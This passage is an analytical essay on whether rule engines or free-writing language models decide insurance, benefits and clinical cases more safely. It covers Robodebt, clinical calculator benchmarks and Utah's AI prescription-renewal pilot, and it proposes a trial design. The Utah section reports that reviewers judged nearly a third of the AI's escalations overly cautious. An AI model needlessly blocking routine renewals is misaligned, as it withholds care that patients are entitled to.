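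A system can also have the right field but put the wrong fact in it. If a language model misreads the file, as weaker models often did in the tax experiments, the engine calculates correctly from the wrong input. In Robodebt, the wrong input was an averaged income figure. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) observed that the calculation had not changed, but the information going into it had.

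Rule engines have an advantage here, because they can show people the entered facts and let them make corrections. But the facts shown must be the ones the engine uses. The security guard confirmed his annual income online because the figure was correct, but the software then used fortnightly figures he had never confirmed. An insurer could repeat this mistake by asking a patient to confirm "home exercise: yes" when the result depends on a separate entry, "exercise plan: no".

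Staff may also trust a result because it looks exact. A debt of A$5,874.53 seems to come from someone's accounts, but the cents in this one came from dividing up an annual total. The woman who received the demand had told the department that she left the job in question in November 2010, and she supplied bank statements and an employment contract. A compliance officer still decided, wrongly, that she had worked there all year, as the tax record indicated. Her debt was eventually reduced to zero. Someone with the right inputs can easily recalculate an exact figure, but its precision makes them less likely to doubt it. A model's fluent refusal letter can also make staff less likely to doubt a decision, and they can't check the letter by recalculating it.

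### Two hundred identical errors or two hundred scattered ones

Suppose an insurer decides 10,000 scan requests, and rereading a file costs $40. One wrong rule that covers 2% of the requests produces 200 identical errors, while a system that errs at random 2% of the time produces about 200 scattered ones (usually between 172 and 228).

| | One wrong rule | Scattered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a random check of 100 files includes an error | 87% | 87% |
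| Files to reread after finding the first error | About 200 | About 10,000 |
| Cost of rereading them | $8,000 | $400,000 |
| Result if a patient reapplies with the same file | Wrong again | Right 98% of the time |
| People affected | Everyone in the same circumstances | Anyone |

The first row is the same for both systems because a random check is equally likely to hit either kind of error. Identical errors become easier to deal with only after someone has recognised one. Engineers can improve the odds of finding one by writing a test case for every rule. The test for a wrong rule is certain to expose it if the tester knows the right answer, whereas a random error would appear in only one test in 50.

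Recognising the error is the difficult part. A reviewer who shares the misunderstanding behind the rule will pass all 200 files, as happened when the Ombudsman accepted debts that followed from the available data. The same reviewer would probably notice scattered errors, because the wrong decisions would differ from those in similar files.

Errors caused by one wrong rule are much easier to repair than errors that differ from case to case. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records that the government had already refunded A$707.9 million of the roughly A$751 million it collected, or 94%. This was possible because the government could look up which debts relied on averaging. Identifying them still took a huge programme, and a refund doesn't undo years of hardship. But if the same number of people had each suffered a different mistake, most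 of them might never have got their money back.

Fairness is harder to judge. When errors are scattered, two identical patients get different decisions, which is unfair to the one who gets the wrong decision. A wrong rule gives both the same decision, but the whole burden of its errors falls on one group. Robodebt was usually accurate for people with steady pay and wrong for people with irregular work, many of whom could least afford the debts it demanded. Because Robodebt's victims shared a grievance, they were able to sue together, whereas people harmed by scattered errors each have to prove their own case.

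The table also assumes that the insurer knows how many errors there will be. Suppose a rule decides 20% of requests and has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. The expected number of errors is again 200, but the actual number is either 0 or 2,000. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average, is 600, compared with 14 for the random errors. An insurer that could cope with 200 errors a year might not survive 2,000.

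The usual protection is to start with a small trial, which only helps if someone checks its results against the truth. A trial on 500 requests would limit the damage to about 100 errors. The Australian department ran a pilot in 2015 and began the online system in July 2016 with only 1,000 cases, but neither step stopped Robodebt. Checking those results would have meant comparing them with people's actual fortnightly pay.

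Language models that write freely can also produce large batches of similar errors. A model that treats "exercises at home as instructed" as proof of an exercise plan may do so for every patient whose doctor uses the phrase, and so may every other insurer's copy of that model. These errors are harder to trace because no line of code identifies the affected patients.

### The cost of keeping rules current

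Correct rules become wrong when the law or policy changes. Companies that built expert systems in the 1980s found that this could be expensive. These programs applied hundreds or thousands of if-then rules, which engineers wrote after interviewing specialists. The interviews were slow, partly because experts often couldn't state the rules they followed. Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the field, called this stage the bottleneck.

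Maintenance was the other problem. Digital Equipment Corporation used a system called XCON to work out which parts each computer order needed. In *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987), Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. Any new rule could also affect when an old one applied. Most of the more than 19 million possible pairs of rules didn't interact, but engineers had to find the ones that did. XCON still worked well enough, but it was becoming so hard to change that the company was rewriting it in a new language.

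The problem persists. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) wrote in its response to a state audit that its ageing computer system had "presented tremendous challenges" to the agency, businesses and workers.

Language models have made it much cheaper to draft rules. In the compiled AI experiments, having a model write each program probably cost less than a dollar. But unchecked drafts are much less reliable than expert rules. GPT-5 got far fewer tax cases right when it wrote the rules itself than when it had human-encoded rules and worked examples. In Acar and Goldweber's test, the most common model-written version of a security rule was sometimes unsafe.

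These experiments measured accuracy or computing costs, not experts' hours, so they don't establish how much an organisation would save overall. Models have probably removed most of the typing and some of the interviewing. Someone who understands the policy still has to check the result, though newer models may make that quicker by writing better drafts. Faster drafting also adds a risk that an agency able to encode a policy in an afternoon may put it into use before anyone has asked whether it is lawful. Even without language models, Robodebt went from a first sketch in late 2014 to Cabinet approval in March 2015.

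Updates should be easier to check than new rules. After Evolent's one-word change to its scan guideline, an insurer with a rule engine could have asked a model to draft the edit and then rerun last year's 10,000 requests under both versions. If 60 decisions changed, staff would need to read only those 60 files to check whether the new rule followed the revised guideline. This comparison would expose an edit that changed too much, but not an error present in both versions, such as the insurer having misread its own policy from the start.

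## Direct comparisons and the quality of the evidence

Nobody ran a flexible system alongside Robodebt or MiDAS, so we can't tell from those failures whether one would have done less harm. Finding out would require testing several designs on the same cases. The few studies that do this mostly favour the constrained design, but its builders usually also gave it information, tuning or human help that the other designs lacked.

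### Advice for 800 students

*Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (Atkinson, 2026) compared six systems on the records of 800 Open University students. On days 14, 28, 56 and 112 of a course, each system had to recommend a call from a tutor, extra material, a reminder, a lighter workload or no action.

Three systems used GPT-4o "zero-shot", without any training or examples for this task. One retrieved summaries of the student's record, one could also query a database using SQL, and one received 12 facts about the student, such as the latest score. The other three systems passed the same 12 facts to a small trained model. One used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The other two used the same small transformer, the kind of network that language models use, and differed only in which language model explained the transformer's decisions.

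Atkinson scored every recommendation against a reference rule. The table shows the results at day 56, along with those for a later version of the retrieval system that had a corrective prompt.

| System | Matched the rule | Share of students it acted on, compared with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with retrieval | 67.2% | 28.2 points too high |
| GPT-4o with retrieval and SQL | 59.1% | 30.6 points too high |
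| GPT-4o with 12 facts | 89.8% or 51.9% | 43.6 points too high |
| GPT-4o with retrieval and corrective prompt | 87.8% | 5.6 points too low |
| XGBoost | 93.6% | About right |
| Small transformer (tested on other students) | 95.6% | 1.7 points too high |

GPT-4o, given the 12 facts, recommended action for 73% of students, although the rule called for no action in 70.1% of cases. At a university with 10,000 students, that would mean more than 4,000 unnecessary contacts in each round of advice.

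However, the paper gives this system's score as 51.9% in the text and 89.8% in the main results table. If the system acted on 73.5% of students and the rule acted on 29.9%, they disagreed on at least 43.6% of students, so the system matched the rule at most 56.4% of the time. Only the lower score is consistent with this. If the higher score is correct, GPT-4o was nearly as good as XGBoost and the main finding is wrong. The share of students who needed action at day 14 also differs between tables, with 10.3% in one and 93.0% in another.

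Even if the main finding is right, it is weak evidence about architecture, because the trained models learned Atkinson's own rule from labelled examples and GPT-4o saw none. The rule recommends, for example, a tutor's call if the score is below 40 and a reminder if work is more than seven days late. It uses six facts, and the trained models received five of them among their 12 inputs. The sixth, the student's final result, changes the answer only in rare combinations. XGBoost therefore had to work out a few thresholds from thousands of examples, while GPT-4o had to guess them.

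The corrective prompt supports this reading. It told GPT-4o that most students need no help, gave criteria for each action and included examples. The system went from acting too often to acting too rarely, but the error was only a fifth as large. By day 112 it matched the rule 87.6% of the time, compared with 89.9% for XGBoost. Atkinson concludes that prompts can't calibrate a model reliably and that only training can. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o did badly because nobody had told it the criteria. (Atkinson wrote the prompt after seeing the errors and also lowered the temperature, so this wasn't an independent test.)

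All the facts in the study came from a structured dataset, so it also did not test whether a model could extract them from an adviser's notes, the stage at which a constrained system is most likely to fail. No student received a call as a result of the study, so nobody knows whether following the rule would have helped. Atkinson, whose company develops the pipeline, acknowledges most of these limits.

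### Clinical calculations

Doctors use formulas to estimate a patient's risk of stroke, need for a liver transplant, and the like. These formulas resemble an insurer's written rules, since the right answer follows from the facts. Goodell and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 48 such calculations. They compared unaided models with models that had retrieval, a tool for running code, or purpose-built calculators. With a calculator, the model reads the case and enters the values, and conventional software computes the result.

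Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, gives these error rates from the study:

| Model | Unaided | With purpose-built calculators |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-based | 88% | 16% |
| GPT-based | 64% | 4.8% |

The calculators also did better than retrieval or the code tool alone. *Why Are Large Language Models Bad at Medical Math?*, the team's own account, attributes the improvement to better resources rather than a smarter model. The results are good evidence for using code for exact calculations, and the gains are too large to come from tuning alone.

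A newer model may need less help. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, put the right formula in the prompt and left the calculation to the model. On 1,100 cases, this raised the accuracy of the mid-range model GLM-4.6V from 51.9% to 81.5%. So about 30 points of its shortfall came from not remembering the formula, which an insurer could fix by including the policy. (The model could also run code and may sometimes have done so.)

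Krohn-Grimberghe then gave the 198 cases that GLM-4.6V still got wrong to the stronger GPT-5.2-Thinking, which could use search and other tools. It solved 140. If it would also solve every case that GLM-4.6V had solved, its overall accuracy would be between 94.7% and 97.4%, depending on how many of the remaining errors are faults in the benchmark. That is close to the accuracy of the GPT-based model with calculators, though the two studies used different cases. A strong model with the formula and general tools may therefore gain little accuracy from a purpose-built calculator.

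General tools don't always help this much. In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026) gave agents web browsers and code tools for diagnosis and medical questions, and accuracy rose only modestly. The gain was probably smaller because most of those tasks have no formula to look up.

Calculators can be wrong too. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the calculators that had supplied the benchmark's answer key. In one calculator, a programmer had typed "liver_diease", so every patient with liver disease got zero points for it. A system that used this calculator would have made the same mistake for all of them, and the benchmark would have marked the wrong answers correct. *AgentMD* (2025) built 2,164 calculators automatically from medical papers and reported that they were just over 85% accurate in quality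 checks, so as many as one in seven could contain a fault. With these calculators, AgentMD predicted risks with 87.7% accuracy, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4.

The model also has to choose the right calculator. Wan, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested this on 100 multiple-choice questions in *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*. The best model, OpenAI's o1, got 66.0% right, while two human annotators averaged 79.5%. Newer models probably choose better, but if a model picks the wrong calculator, the calculator can't correct that error.

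When a decision has to be explained, the steps behind the final number must also be correct. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) checked whether a model had chosen the right formula, read the right values and calculated correctly. These checks reduced GPT-4o's score from 62.7% to 43.6%, according to the results Krohn-Grimberghe collected. Many of its correct answers had been reached through faulty steps, which a patient who asked for the reasons would have been given.

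### A simulated shop

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Akarlar (2025) had GPT-4o set the price and advertising budget of a simulated online shop each week for 52 weeks. In the first design, GPT-4o acted alone. In the second, code corrected any decision that broke a rule, such as a minimum profit margin of 15%. The third, called Chimera, added a statistical model that forecast each decision's effect on profit and customers' trust.

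Akarlar ran each design with a balanced instruction, one that favoured high sales and one that favoured high margins. These are the total profits:

| Instruction | Model alone | With rules | With rules and forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | $1.34 million | $1.69 million | $1.89 million |
| High sales | −$99,000 | $658,000 | $1.52 million |
| High margins | $1.62 million | $1.69 million | $1.96 million |

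The comparison between the first two designs is more useful because both received the same instructions. With the high-sales instruction, the model alone proposed prices below cost 43 times in 52 weeks, and the rules turned a loss into a profit. With the high-margins instruction, the rules added only about $70,000. The rules therefore helped more with the worse instruction. They did not protect customers' trust, which none of them covered and which still fell by 10% in the high-margins run.

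Chimera's lead is harder to interpret. In the two biased runs, Akarlar told the other designs to pursue sales or margins but told Chimera to maximise both profit and trust, with the bias added as background. When all three designs had the same balanced instruction, Chimera earned 12% more than the design with rules alone. Its forecasting model had also learned from 25,000 simulated episodes, apparently in the same kind of shop as the test, and a real business has no such copy of its market to train a model on.

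Each result comes from a single simulated year with one random seed, in a simulator that Akarlar wrote. Akarlar also reports two figures for how much trust the model lost on its own in the high-margins run, 48.6% in the text and 32.8% in the table. A model-checking program examined 174 million states of the rules and found no violations, which is strong evidence that the code enforces its limits but not that the limits are the right ones. Setting a price also doesn't require reasons that a customer could contest.

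### Utah's prescription renewals

Since January 2026, Utah has let a company called Doctronic use an AI chatbot to renew prescriptions for real patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system can renew 191 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't issue new prescriptions, change a treatment or renew controlled drugs, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The AI recommends whether to renew, and in the first phase a doctor has to approve every renewal.

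In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review them agreed 91% of the time. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two supported renewal in 97% of cases. The AI escalated the other 28% of requests, and reviewers considered 31% of the clinical escalations overly cautious.

These rates imply 720 recommended renewals per 1,000 requests, including about 22 that neither doctor supported. Doctors can stop those 22 now, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase, which would catch about two of the 22. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a stricter plan, in which doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. *Is AI ready to take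 over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

The agreement rates have two weaknesses. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has begun an independent review. The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a new symptom, the renewal could look appropriate to both doctors. The Ombudsman's report on Robodebt had the same weakness.

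Doctors outside the company have raised this concern. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, partly because patients who refill a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians wrote that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition, and that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

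About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. This is reassuring about the AI and doctors together, but less so about the AI alone. Even if none of the first 250 patients had a serious incident, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. The office also had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

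The pilot can't show whether the list of drugs made the system safer, because Utah didn't test a version without it. The pilot also didn't compare the system with ordinary renewals by doctors, who make mistakes and keep patients waiting. A delay also harms a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets. One of Doctronic's chief executives told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, but the five-month results would not necessarily apply to the tuned version.

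### Weaknesses across the studies

The best-supported finding is that weaker models make far fewer serious mistakes when code does the exact calculations. Separate teams found this for clinical formulas and for taxes, though for taxes it held only for most of the models tested. There is much less evidence that constraints improve decisions that need judgement, and several weaknesses in the existing studies make constraints look better than they should.

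Most researchers tested systems they had built themselves. Their results can still be correct, but people look harder for faults in their own system than in its rivals. Atkinson's transformer first matched the rule only 8.6% of the time at day 14. Atkinson found that the software had exported an untrained version, fixed this and other parts of the training, and retested the transformer on different students, where it scored 99.8%. The repair was legitimate, but the GPT-4o systems might also have improved if someone had investigated their failures as carefully. Magesh and colleagues, who had no product to sell, found much higher error rates in legal research tools than the vendors' advertising implied. Independent tests of constrained products might also find more errors than their developers report.

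The baselines are often old. Atkinson and Akarlar both used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and no comparison here includes the strongest models of late 2026. Specialised systems can quickly lose their lead over general models. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* describes research in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat two specialised clinical tools on every evaluation. In the tax experiments, a rule engine helped GPT-4o greatly but GPT-5.1 hardly at all.

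Some tests are also too small to separate a real advantage from luck. Seck's comparison used 11 insurance appeals, and Akarlar's used one simulated year per condition. Atkinson's had 800 students, but even a large sample can't show whether the reference rule was sensible, because every score depends on that rule.

Constrained systems often come with extra human work. People encoded the tax rules, tuned the fixed workflows and reviewed the appeals that Seck's system referred. If a constrained system does better, the cause may be the constraint, the extra work or both. An insurer with 200 hours of a nurse's time needs to know whether to use them for encoding the policy, writing better instructions or reviewing more files, but none of these studies compares those options.

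Another problem is that some researchers use a language model to judge the results, which can be misleading. In Atkinson's study, the two systems that shared the small transformer made identical decisions, but the judge gave one 0.849 and the other 0.918, apparently because different models wrote their explanations. It also scored GPT-4o with SQL higher than GPT-4o with plain retrieval (0.818 to 0.743), although the SQL version matched the rule less often. A judge like this could score a generative model's fluent refusal higher than a short template that states the correct reason.

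Few studies measure what happens to the people affected by the decisions. The best evidence of that kind comes from Robodebt and MiDAS, neither of which had a comparison group. The experiments have comparison groups, but their decisions didn't affect anyone. The Utah case involves real patients but has no comparison group and few outcomes so far.

### A fair trial

To test whether a free-writing model or a rule engine is better at deciding scan requests, an insurer should use the same version of a current model in both systems, so that the only difference is what the model may decide.

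Both also need the same rules. The free-writing model's prompt should include the full policy and any decisions that engineers made while encoding it. If they decided that "lack of meaningful improvement" means that the pain score fell by less than 30%, the prompt should include that definition. Otherwise the trial would repeat the flaw in the student study.

Human effort is the hardest thing to equalise. Each team could have 200 hours to build its system, to spend on code, prompts or test cases. Each system could then refer exactly 2,000 of 10,000 requests to nurses, using any selection method. A third version that refers 2,000 requests at random would show how much of the benefit comes simply from giving nurses more files.

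Two clinicians should decide each request from the policy and the file, without seeing either system's answer, and a third should settle disagreements. The insurer should not take the answer key from the rule engine, which is how the researchers got theirs for the altered tax cases. The requests should include reworded notes, contradictory files and requests for the wrong body part, and the policy should change partway through. The insurer should report the results for these separately from ordinary requests, since a trial with many unusual cases could favour a different system than one with few.

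Accuracy alone would miss most of what matters, so the trial should record five things.

| Measure | How to count it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of errors | Clinicians grade the harm without knowing which system erred | A missed tumour counts the same as an unnecessary scan |
| Coverage | Share of requests decided without a nurse | A system looks accurate because it decides only easy cases |
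| Silent errors | Wrong decisions that take effect with no referral or warning | Errors that a nurse would catch count the same as errors nobody sees |
| Successful appeals | Share of all wrong refusals that patients get overturned | Few appeals look like few mistakes |
| Staff time | Hours spent building, reviewing and updating | The cost of human help disappears |

Evaluations should measure the severity of errors separately from accuracy, because a system with high average accuracy can still make dangerous mistakes. Ahn describes a test of an AI agent for cancer care in which experts judged 91.0% of the agent's 245 responses correct but six potentially harmful.

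A system with more successful appeals may still leave fewer patients wrongly refused. Suppose the free-writing model wrongly refuses 100 patients, of whom 10 appeal and win. The rule engine wrongly refuses 60, of whom 20 appeal and win because they can see from their letters exactly which document is missing. The rule engine has twice as many successful appeals, but it leaves 40 patients wrongly refused, compared with 90 for the free-writing model. Many wrongly refused patients may never appeal, as happened in Michigan, so the insurer has to audit a random sample of refusals to find them.

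The trial would need two stages. In the first, both systems would silently decide the same requests while staff kept making the real decisions. Ahn recommends such silent trials before clinical agents influence care. Silent trials are safe and allow a direct comparison on every file, but they can't measure appeals, because patients never receive the systems' letters. In the second stage, the insurer would randomly assign new requests to one system or the other, with a nurse checking every refusal, and follow the patients for several months. The nurses would prevent some errors, so the insurer should record each system's proposed decision as well as the final one.

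The number of requests depends on how rare the errors are. If the two systems have error rates of $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number needed for each is roughly

$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% error rate from a 1% rate at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 2,300 requests per system. If only severe errors count, and their rates are 0.2% and 0.1%, it needs about 23,500 per system. The silent stage could need fewer if both systems tend to fail on the same files. Even so, clinicians would have to check thousands of mostly correct decisions, so several insurers would probably have to share the work.
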